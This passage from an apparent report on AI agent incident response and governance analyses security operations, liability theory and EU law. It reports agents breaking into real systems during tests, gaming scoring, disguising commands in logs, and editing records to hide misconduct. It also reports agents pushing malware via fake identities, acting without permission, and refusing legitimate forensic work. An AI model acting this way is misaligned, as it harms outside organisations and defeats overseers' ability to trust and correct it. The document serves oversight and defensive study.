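OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts is meant to change that response. The monitoring system pages security and research staff at any hour, and they may end the test themselves. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing is now the default, whereas in June the staff needed a reason to stop. Saying that the activity is only a test does not justify continuing, because the June alert was true.

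Under the rule, staff would have paused the tests by 13:03 on 19 July, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. This assumes that OpenAI met its target of sending a notification within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and that staff took another 30 minutes to decide.

An agent can still do a lot in half an hour. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents took 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face, which it dates from 9 to 13 July. That is an average of two or three a minute, or 60 to 90 actions in a 30-minute wait. Most of the actions failed, but a few gave the agents credentials, and stopping the agents afterwards would not have revoked those credentials.

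The rule also depends on people judging carefully which alarms are false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes human reviewers who dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so some of the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Those reviewers made the mistake without the pressure of an overnight emergency. Frequent false pages would also cause alert fatigue. OpenAI is building a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page, and it eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without any human decision.

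When a model probes its environment aggressively or unexpectedly gains internet access during Anthropic's own hacking tests, a classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, who then decides whether the test may start again. This seems clearly right for tests, since a wrongly stopped test can run again. But stopping an agent that processes payments or handles hospital records also does harm, so a company that runs such agents has to decide in advance which ones stop by default.

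In general, many people should be able to stop an agent, but only a few should be able to restart it. Anyone on call should be able to pause an agent without first finding its owner, because a mistaken pause is easy to reverse. OpenAI says its revised plan will name who decides on pausing, isolating systems, notifying others and approving a restart.

That authority also has to cover every copy of the agent, and staff can only use it on copies that someone has listed. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that it had shut down everything running on the research model's family. On 29 July, ten days after it began stopping the tests, it found one more version still in use.

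### Keeping the evidence

Responders can destroy evidence of what happened when they remove what an intruder left behind. OpenAI saved the server's storage on 5 July before rebuilding it. The rebuild wiped the agents' messages from the live system. The saved copy presumably still contained them, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know that the message channel existed, and the company restarted the tests before the right people had seen the evidence.

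On 20 July, preserved files led OpenAI and Hugging Face to realize they were investigating the same incident. The agents had kept stolen material in someone's account on an outside storage service, and the files that responders saved from it included Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its records. If OpenAI had simply deleted the files, the two companies might have continued investigating separately.

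Since a paused agent keeps its conversation, the sensible order is to pause the agent, copy the records and then clean up. The copy should come early because agents can alter records. An agent at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, proposed harmful code to a public software project. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent edited its earlier public activity to look harmless after somebody challenged it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that investigators usually treat logs and message histories as traces of the conduct they are examining, but here the agent was also changing those traces.

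A company should also keep the exact version of the model, its instructions and the harness settings, so that investigators can restart the agent from any point in its session and change one thing to see whether it behaves differently. Anthropic did this with the sessions in which its models had attacked real systems during tests. One model had stopped by itself on realising that its target was real, which the company first cited as an encouraging sign. When Anthropic reran the session, the model continued the attack in most of the repeats. Without the saved model, the company would probably still take one lucky run as evidence that the model stops when it realises a target is real.

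### Reading 70,000 messages

When many agents work together, the cause of an action in one session may lie in another, so an investigator may not be able to explain it by following a single agent. At OpenAI's invitation, two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied one such group of agents. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

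One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. The investigators drew 30 sessions at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this agent. Someone who read only one of those nine sessions would see the request that started its work, but not the chain of requests behind it.

Glancing at each message for ten seconds would take one person 194 hours. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which gives three people working eight hours a day 144 hours. They also had about 1,300 extremely long session records. They therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". Even simple facts could be mistaken. The investigators first thought a word that recurred in the messages was a phase of a joint project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

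The records were also imperfect. In roughly 7% of the sessions they examined, an agent had in places made one command look like another, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Both statements could be true if the logs accurately recorded what the agent appeared to request while the machine did something else. A separate log of network traffic would help settle such cases.

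After it was attacked, Hugging Face ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline and list the stolen credentials, which it says took hours instead of days. Commercial models had refused the work because the log was full of real attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also avoided sending the credentials in the log outside the company. It advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one. That seems good advice for any SOC, if someone also checks a sample of the model's findings by hand.

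Wijk and colleagues disclose that their independence was limited. OpenAI defined the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, and admit that some of their editorial choices were influenced by a worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. Their remit excluded OpenAI's investigation and planned changes, so what is known about the staff decisions of 27 June and 5 July comes from OpenAI. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate Anthropic's own incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to its employees.

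### Whom to tell

The first people to tell are those whose systems the agent entered, because only they can replace the stolen credentials and check for other damage. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found the credentials. Anthropic identified three incidents on Friday 24 July and notified the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. The two it could reach by then had noticed nothing, so nobody was protecting their systems during the delay.

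When an agent uses other people's accounts, more people need to be told. On 28 July, in an update to its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents in the Hugging Face case had also used four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the services' owners. Software vendors need to know about flaws in their products, and Hugging Face also went to law enforcement. The law requires some of these notifications, but a company that waits until an incident has begun to decide whom to notify first will lose time.

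Public disclosure can also help other companies find their own incidents. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing whose agents it had faced. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. When OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, Anthropic began searching its old test records and found break-ins that its monitoring had not reported.

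Early notices are more reliable about what happened than about why. On 21 July OpenAI said that the agents had been intent on finding solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring. On 30 July Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the company's incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. A first notice can safely give the times, systems and credentials involved, and leave the agents' motives until somebody has studied the records.

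### Where the time went in other cases

| Case | From first harm to first notice | From notice to stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | About three months or more | The same day, long after the harmful runs had ended |
| AISI's test | Up to three days | Within an hour |
| Meta's internal agent | About two hours for the whole incident | Not reported separately |

Nearly all of Anthropic's delay in responding came from not noticing the incidents. The earliest of the three it disclosed in July happened in April, and a fourth, from January, came to light only in August. None of the runs involved more than about 34 hours of active work, so a rule about stopping them could not have helped once the review began. The company halted all its hacking tests on the first day anyway, which was sensible because the faulty internet connection might still have been open.

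AISI reacted much faster than OpenAI once it had an alert. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had acted against real people. Within an hour of the alert, the team had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI did not treat the test's purpose as an excuse. But the agent had been active since 25 July, undetected because AISI had general network monitoring and nothing designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

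ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes a March 2026 incident that began when a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague used an agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer without permission. When an engineer acted on the advice, large amounts of data became visible to engineers who were not authorised to see it. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed the faulty guidance and that the incident lasted about two hours. Pausing the agent would not have ended the exposure, because a person had made the harmful change. Responders needed someone who could restore the old access settings, and they needed to preserve the agent's advice and a record of what the engineer did with it.

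In the AISI case, people outside the institute prevented the worst harm before its staff knew anything was wrong. The agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer, the volunteer who decides which changes to accept, into approving it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer that the change contained malware, and that the agent used a second account to try to discredit the student. The maintainer refused the code. Neither person had to recognise an AI agent or follow an emergency plan, because open-source projects already require a person to read a stranger's code before accepting it, and this review was the only step where the agent could not act at its own speed.

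## Who answers for a decision no person made

After responders stop an agent, patients, customers, regulators and insurers may all ask who was responsible for what it did. They may want an explanation, compensation or someone to blame, and the same person may not be answerable for all three. When no person made the decision, whoever was on duty is often the easiest to name.

### Four hundred accounts

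Suppose a hospital in the European Union has an agent that responds to attacks at night. As in the table for the invented SOC, it may disable an ordinary staff account on its own if it reports this to the on-call analyst. One night the IT department moves staff logins to a new server without telling the SOC. At 3:00 a.m., 400 accounts seem to be logging in from an unfamiliar address. The agent takes this for an attack with stolen passwords and disables the accounts, one every two seconds. Nurses and doctors lose access to medication records and have to work on paper. The analyst opens the first report at 3:09 and phones the IT department. The agent finishes disabling the accounts at 3:13, and the analyst learns at 3:15 that there is no attack. Staff regain access at 3:50.

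By 3:09 the agent had disabled 270 accounts, so pausing it then would have saved only 130. A rule requiring it to ask for approval after ten accounts would have saved 390. The hospital had no such rule because the engineer who set the permission was thinking of one employee at a time.

At least five parties had a part in this, and the hospital needs different records to establish each one:

| Party | What they decided | Fields that show it |
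|---|---|---|
| Owner (the manager who approved the agent) | That it should act alone at night | Owner's name, date of approval, stated purpose, test results the owner saw |
| Configurer (the engineer who set its permissions) | That it could disable accounts without asking, with no upper limit | Permissions in force at 3:00, who last changed them and when, whether they were the supplier's defaults |
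| On-call analyst | When to look and when to intervene | When the report was sent, delivered and opened, what it showed, other open alerts, whether the analyst could pause the agent |
| Supplier (the company that sells the agent) | The harness, standing instructions and defaults | Software version, last update, notice given to the hospital |
| Model developer | How the model was trained, and when to change it | Exact model version, the input it received, its reply |

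The IT department also contributed, so the hospital needs the department's record of the server move and a note of whether the agent could read it.

The agent's log contains few of these fields. The paging system records to the second when the analyst opened the report, while the supplier and the model developer keep much of their evidence on their own servers. The hospital can therefore prove the actions of the analyst, its most junior participant, long before those of the companies.

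The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a harder case, in which agents that plan, retrieve information and carry out payments each contribute to a wrong decision, so investigators can't find where the error arose from any single log. They recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory, a method for finding the causes of an incident in the system as a whole. In the hospital case, investigators using it would examine the missing limit and the unannounced server move as well as the analyst.

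### When nobody had enough control

The philosophical debate over such cases goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between actions. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the operator. Someone who burns down a house by using a candle carelessly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects that.

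This arrangement fails for a machine that learns while it works, because no manual can list what it will do. Matthias concludes that neither the maker nor the operator controls it well enough to deserve blame. Society must then either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

The analyst's position resembles that of the technician in Matthias's example, who remotely drives a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, so nobody would blame the technician if the vehicle fell into a hole during a sandstorm. Society shares such losses through taxes and insurance. Matthias also says that people cannot supervise a machine that is too fast for them or knows more than they do. He doesn't think putting an expert beside every machine is the answer, since a hospital with enough experts would not need the machine. Likewise, a SOC that buys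 an agent because it cannot staff the night shift would not need the agent if it had enough analysts to supervise it.

The argument only partly fits today's agents. A language model normally does not change while it works, so the engineer could have tested the hospital's agent on a staged server move and seen the same kind of mistake. But nobody can predict the agent's behaviour just by inspecting the model, and that behaviour also depends on what the agent finds as it works.

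The main objection is that somebody chose to switch the machine on, knowing it could make mistakes, just as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite they didn't predict. Matthias grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky machine without proper warning, but treats this as a separate matter, since a safe alternative may not exist. He also thinks statistics about a machine's usual performance do not help, because they cannot rule out an error in a given case.

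The objection seems stronger on this last point. An owner who knows how often an agent mistakes harmless activity for an attack can decide how many accounts to put at risk and answer for that decision. The gap then shrinks to the mistake at 3 a.m., for which perhaps nobody deserves blame, although somebody can still owe an explanation and compensation.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

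Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame often lands on a person who had little control. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technical system and its makers at the expense of the nearest operator.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot handed control back to startled pilots after ice blocked the speed sensors. Elish argues that public accounts of both accidents stressed human error and gave less weight to how designers had divided control between people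 and machines.

The hospital's incident report could truthfully state that the analyst took nine minutes to open the alert, and a quicker analyst would have saved more accounts. But even an analyst who opened the first report immediately would have needed the same six minutes to find that there was no attack, and by then the agent would have disabled 180 accounts. Saving more than the other 220 would have meant pausing the agent before knowing whether the attack was real.

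Requiring approval could make this worse. If the agent had sent 400 requests, each with a confidently worded summary, a tired analyst might have approved them all. The result for the wards would have been the same, but the analyst would have been recorded as approving every decision.

One objection to Elish's account is that it can excuse real negligence. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the safety driver, who police said had been streaming a television show, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver may have been careless, but the company had also designed a job in which attention was likely to lapse. Elish's account still allows that an operator can be at fault, but it gives investigators a reason to compare a person's share of the blame with what a careful person in the same position could have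 prevented.

### Control without pressing the button

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a standard for designing systems so that people stay responsible for them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), written for the debate on autonomous weapons, uses John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical account of control, as Matthias does. They conclude that people can control a system without approving each of its actions if the system meets two conditions.

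The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to relevant facts about its environment. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible.

The hospital's agent fails on tracking. Its owners had an overriding reason to keep clinicians connected to patient records, but the agent treated the four-hundredth account the same way as the first. It also had no access to the most relevant fact, the server move.

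It probably fails on tracing too, even though every form has a name on it. The manager who approved the agent did not know that its permission had no upper limit, and the engineer who did know was unaware of what a lockout would do to a ward at night. One review by someone who understood both would have met the condition, and might well have led to a limit.

A common objection is that tracking does not settle whose reasons count. The head of security wants intruders out immediately, and the head nurse wants the records open. This conflict has no general solution, so the hospital has to settle it in advance, for example by requiring approval before the agent acts on any account in the emergency department. Another objection is that a company could satisfy tracing by appointing a scapegoat, but the knowledge requirement rules out someone appointed in name only. For a SOC, this theory is still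 the most useful of the three, because a team can check both conditions before the agent starts work.

### The duties in the EU AI Act

Lawmakers have turned some of these ideas into duties. The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes a provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and markets it, from a deployer, which uses it professionally. Here the supplier is the provider and the hospital the deployer. The strictest duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk:

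- Article 12 requires a system that automatically records events over its lifetime.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.
- Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
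- Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents.

A hospital analyst who can watch the agent but may not pause it does not have the oversight authority that Article 26 mentions, regardless of job description.

The duties on logging and oversight were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those classed as high-risk through product safety law. Article 73 is outside the postponed part of the Act, but it applies to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them start on the new dates.

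A system on the market before those dates is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Suppliers of agents change models often, so how long the exemption lasts could depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short. The EU's AI Office directly supervises some AI systems, mainly those whose maker also developed the underlying model. For these systems, the amended Act lets the office impose fines up to five years after an infringement. A company that deletes its logs after six months could later lack the evidence to defend itself.

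### Is a defensive agent high-risk?

These duties would help the hospital's patients only if its agent is high-risk, and it probably isn't. A system can be high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs outside assessment under EU safety law, as many medical devices do, but the hospital's agent is neither. A system can also be high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The entry for critical infrastructure covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, but it does not include hospitals.

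An electricity company would find it harder to tell whether the same agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interpret the Act's categories. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the guidelines, says AI used solely for cyber security falls outside the critical infrastructure category. But the amended Act also counts a component as a safety component if its failure endangers people's health and safety. Another law firm's briefing, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, says the consequences of a malfunction can be enough to qualify a component, whatever its stated purpose.

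An agent that can lock a power station's operators out of the control system is a cyber security tool whose failure may endanger people, so both readings fit it. The draft guidelines also predate the amendment's final text. An agent that can only read logs seems clearly outside the category. A cautious company would follow the high-risk rules for an agent that can disable operators' accounts until the Commission or a court decides.

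Annex III also covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A security agent that scores employees to find likely insider threats comes close to that, though its supplier would say it looks for threats and does not manage staff. Putting a person in the loop would not change whether the agent is covered, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes.

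The hospital's agent was dangerous because it could disable hundreds of accounts, and classifying AI systems by purpose largely overlooks that power. The hospital does already have one duty under the amended Article 4, which requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI. Until the European Union weakened the article in July, it required them to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

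### Who must report, and when

The hospital cannot wait until the classification question is settled, because other laws have much shorter deadlines. The NIS2 Directive of 2022, the EU's general cyber security law, covers healthcare providers above a certain size. It counts any event that compromises the availability of data or services as an incident, even if there was no attacker, and providers must report the incident if it caused or could have caused severe disruption.

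| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Does it cover the lockout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | The organisation whose service suffered | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month after that notice | Probably, since clinicians lost access to records |
| General Data Protection Regulation | The organisation that controls the personal data | 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Probably, if critical patient data was out of reach |
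| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably not, because the agent is not high-risk |

Data protection law can apply even though nobody stole anything, because a breach can also consist of losing access to personal data. The European Data Protection Board's guidance gives the example of a hospital that cannot reach critical medical data, even temporarily.

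If the hospital became aware of the incident at 3:15, it would have to send an early warning by 3:15 the next morning, stating whether it suspects a malicious act. The final report would have to describe the likely root cause, which the hospital may be unable to establish without the supplier's records.

NIS2 makes it harder to put all the blame on the analyst. It requires an organisation's management body to approve and oversee its cyber security measures, and lets member states hold that body's members liable for infringements. A board that let an agent disable accounts without limit would have to explain that choice.

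Where Article 73 does apply, reports normally go to a national authority. The European Union now directs them to the AI Office when the same company made the model and the system, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure. Providers must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. A provider that rushes out a corrected version without telling them first could break that rule.

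### Courts and prosecutors

Courts have so far shown little sympathy for the argument that software acted on its own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about fares for bereaved relatives. Air Canada suggested that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said, but a tribunal in British Columbia held it responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The sum was small and the ruling binds no other court, but a hospital that blamed its agent would probably be held responsible too.

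California has gone further with a law, in force since January 2026, that bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation or argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, so Matthias's question still arises through those defenses.

Suppliers may also have to answer. In 2024, a US federal judge let a discrimination lawsuit over Workday's applicant-screening software proceed against the company on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. This early ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a patient injured during the lockout could claim from the agent's manufacturer by proving a defect, the injury and a causal link between them,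 without proving negligence. If the manufacturer withheld evidence that a court had ordered it to disclose, the court would presume the defect. The hospital could not use the directive to recover its own losses.

Criminal law leaves a larger gap. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish people who intentionally enter a system without the right to do so. When an agent breaks into another company's computers during a test, as happened several times in 2026, there may be no person who intended it. Prosecutors would need to show that somebody knew what the agent was doing and let it continue, so the record of who read each alert is important evidence.

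The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office. But Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

A developer could argue that the Act's exclusion covers its hacking tests because they were laboratory work, especially if, like OpenAI, it was testing a model it never planned to release. Against this, the tests did not stay in the laboratory. The exclusion's purpose favours the second argument, since lawmakers wanted to spare experiments from paperwork and had little reason to excuse harm to outsiders. Its wording is less clear, because the Act defines real-world testing as something a company sets out to do.

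### What a company can settle in advance

Because the law leaves this much open, organisations have to settle part of the question themselves. The simplest step is to name an owner for every agent, so that responders know whom to call and whoever configures the agent knows who must approve a change. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that policies define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents, and assign responsibility for errors in advance.

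Naming an owner for an agent does not ensure that the owner understands it. A manager listed as the owner of 200 agents would take the blame for failures they had little ability to prevent. The owner should also have the authority and budget to change the agent or switch it off. When an owner leaves, the agent's permissions should be suspended until someone else accepts ownership.

The agencies also want a record of how each agent got its powers. If the hospital's security chief lets an agent disable accounts, and the agent passes that power to a second agent, the record should include both grants, and each should have an expiry date. In one of their scenarios, an organisation checks a purchasing agent's broad permissions only when it installs the agent. An intruder later takes over a minor tool the agent uses and inherits those permissions.

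Expiry dates make somebody renew the decision, but that person can do so out of habit. If a hospital had 40 agents with five powers each, and every grant lasted 30 days, its staff would have 200 renewals a month, or about ten every working day, and would soon develop approval fatigue. With 90-day grants there would be about three a day, leaving time to check whether each power is still needed. A grant can also lapse in the middle of an attack, so the agent's most urgent powers should come up for renewal during working hours.

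A signed record can tie each action to the rules in force at the time. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a system that checks every proposed action against the agent's delegation, the owner's signed rules, and the risk and reversibility given in the target system's own description. It applies the strictest of the three results, and an approval cannot give the agent a power it didn't already have.

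AgentBound then issues a receipt, signed by both the agent and the checking service, that contains the action, the delegation's identifier, the exact version of the owner's rules and the verdict. An auditor can later rerun the check on the same versions to confirm the verdict. For agents that run for months, the delegation stays open but can be revoked, and the system keeps refreshing the rules.

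Such receipts would quickly establish the configurer's part in the hospital case. An auditor would confirm that each of the 400 showed a valid delegation, a rule that allowed the action and a correct verdict, but the receipts would not show whether the rule was wise or the signal true. Kaul and colleagues also assume that nobody has stolen the signing keys and that every action passes through the check, and they leave prompt injection out of scope.

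Contracts cover the parts of the chain outside the organisation. The hospital's contract should require the supplier to provide its records in time for the 24-hour warning, give notice before changing the model or the defaults, and let the hospital keep an old version running while it tests a new one. For high-risk systems, the European Union requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers, including suppliers of AI models, that sets out the information and technical access the provider needs. Breaches can now bring fines. For a hospital agent that is not high-risk, the terms depend on what the hospital can negotiate.

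A supplier's contract may forbid customers to turn its product into a high-risk system. If the hospital does so anyway, for instance by using the agent to evaluate employees, it takes on the provider's duties, and the amended Act does not require the supplier to help. The contract may also cap the supplier's liability. If the cap is a year's fees of €60,000 and the lockout costs €500,000, the hospital bears at least €440,000 even if the supplier's defaults caused the whole loss. The cap does not bind an injured patient, who never signed the contract and can still sue the hospital or the supplier.

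## Testing the monitoring and adjusting the agent's freedom

An owner can answer for an agent only if somebody has measured how well the company supervises it. A month without alarms is poor evidence that supervision works. *The future of governing AI agents*, a post by Elastic, which sells security software, describes a SOC agent that classifies every alert as a false positive. Closing alerts is within its permissions, so no limit stops it and no rule fires. Some of its figures would look excellent, because the queue is always empty and analysts have nothing to review.

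Measuring accuracy would not reveal the problem either. At the SOC where about one alert in 10,000 belonged to a real attack, an agent that closed every alert would be right about 99.99% of the time. Attacks were far more common in the test by Tsegai and colleagues, but their figures imply that the best of the five ordinary designs was still right about 92% of the time when it closed an alert, even though it dismissed 40% of the attacks.

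### Seven measures

A SOC needs several measures at once, because any one of them can improve while supervision gets worse.

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Agents that send records, as a share of all agents in use | Leaves out agents nobody has listed |
| Catch rate | Planted tests that the monitor or a reviewer flags | Tests may be easier to spot than real harm |
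| False alarm rate | Harmless sessions wrongly flagged | Is zero for a monitor that flags nothing |
| Time to detect | From the harmful action to the alert | Ignores incidents nobody has found |
| Time to decide | From the alert to a decision | Is shortest for people who don't read |
| Time to stop | From the decision to the last action | May leave out programs the agent started |
| Decisions that change the outcome | Refusals, corrections and interruptions, as a share of all human decisions | Is low for a good agent and for an inattentive reviewer |

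Measuring coverage requires a count of agents, which few companies have. When Li and colleagues wrote their paper, Uber's sensor was running on 7,200 MacBooks. Uber's later slides count about 30,000 laptops and development machines on which agents may run. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 24%, but the sensor has spread since the paper, so the true share is probably higher. Neither figure includes agents that employees run on private laptops.

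Time to detect can make a SOC look faster than it is, because the metric leaves out incidents nobody found. Suppose a SOC finds nine incidents after two minutes each and a tenth after 90 days. The median is two minutes and the mean is about nine days. If nobody had found the tenth, the mean would also be two minutes. Counting how many incidents outsiders noticed first helps to correct for this.

The share of review decisions that change the outcome is the hardest figure to interpret. If 1% of requests are harmful and a reviewer refuses 60% of those and nothing else, the share is 0.6%. A reviewer who refuses one request in 167 at random would have about the same share. The share can also fall because people have moved their attention elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically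 but also interrupt agents more often, so a SOC that counts only refusals would miss part of their supervision.

Some measures are meaningless on their own. Yan reported both the share of overreach that people blocked and the share of required actions that went ahead, because someone who refuses everything blocks all the overreach.

### Planted tests

A planted test is a harmless imitation of something the monitoring should catch. A tester might have an agent read a file containing a fake login key and send the key to an address the company owns. The key doesn't work, but the records look like those of a real leak. The tester then checks whether the detector raises an alert, what the analyst decides and how long the agent keeps running. One test can contribute to four of the seven measures.

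Somebody outside the shift has to know about the test, or analysts may start notifying customers of a leak that never happened. The tests should also vary because analysts can learn to recognise them, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour under evaluation.

Small tests prove very little. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a SOC agent that got a perfect score on six alerts, of which four seem to have been real attacks. An agent with that score could still miss about half of all attacks, and so could Anthropic's search, which found all four known incidents again. If a SOC plants 60 tests and its monitor catches them all, the SOC can be reasonably confident that the monitor misses fewer than 5% of tests of that kind.

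Planted tests can also measure how well people catch an agent's errors, since their impressions of their own performance are unreliable. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. When they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so a SOC learns little by asking reviewers how sure they are.

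Counting clicks and keystrokes is no better. Participants who resolved the defect spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), presumably because they were reading. They also took 10.8 minutes on average instead of 5.8, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Elastic suggests tracking how long approvals take, whether the reviewer opened the evidence, and whether quick approvals turn out worse than slow ones. Approving a complicated action in three seconds is a bad sign, but a reviewer who takes three minutes may only have stepped away.

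The timing of tests also matters. In two other tasks of the same study, the automatic checks openly failed. People who met a hidden defect immediately after such a failure resolved 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. If the effect is real, a SOC that plants ten tests in one afternoon measures alertness that will be gone by the next morning. Scattering the tests unpredictably over months gives a more accurate figure.

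A test is fair only if the reviewer could have seen the problem. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch an error in the details of one command. It recommends measuring detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental load and recovery, instead of just checking that an approval step exists.

Tests can also help a SOC decide how many actions to send to its reviewers. According to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), sending every action to a reviewer who gets tired can be less safe than sending only some. A SOC could look for the point at which its own reviewers become overloaded by comparing their catch rates on quiet and busy days.

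### Rechecking closed alerts

The usual remedy for an agent that wrongly closes alerts is to re-examine a random sample of the alerts it closed. Analysts investigate each one from the beginning, without seeing the agent's verdict, and somebody compares their conclusions with the agent's.

Suppose the agent closes 5,000 alerts a day, and analysts recheck 300 and find no real attack. By the rule of three, the rate of wrongly closed alerts is below about 1% at 95% confidence, which still allows up to 50 a day. If one of the 300 had been an attack, the limit would have been about 1.6%, or 80 a day. These limits assume that the analysts catch every attack they recheck. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts working without the agent missed 17% of the threats that the agent had wrongly cleared. If the analysts here miss the same share, a clean sample of 300 provides only as much evidence as about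 249 alerts checked without error, and the limit rises from 1% to 1.2%, or 60 a day.

At ten minutes per alert, 300 rechecks a month take 50 hours, or about two and a half hours per working day. After ten months with no errors found, the SOC would have 3,000 rechecks, and the upper limit on the agent's rate of wrong closures would be 0.1%, or five alerts a day, provided the agent stayed the same.

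Random rechecking works poorly when attacks are rare. If one alert in 10,000 is real, a team that receives 5,000 alerts a day will see an attack about every other day. If an agent closed every alert, a random sample of 300 would still contain no missed attacks about 97% of the time. The recheck could rule out a large number of missed attacks, but it would almost certainly not reveal that the agent was missing every attack.

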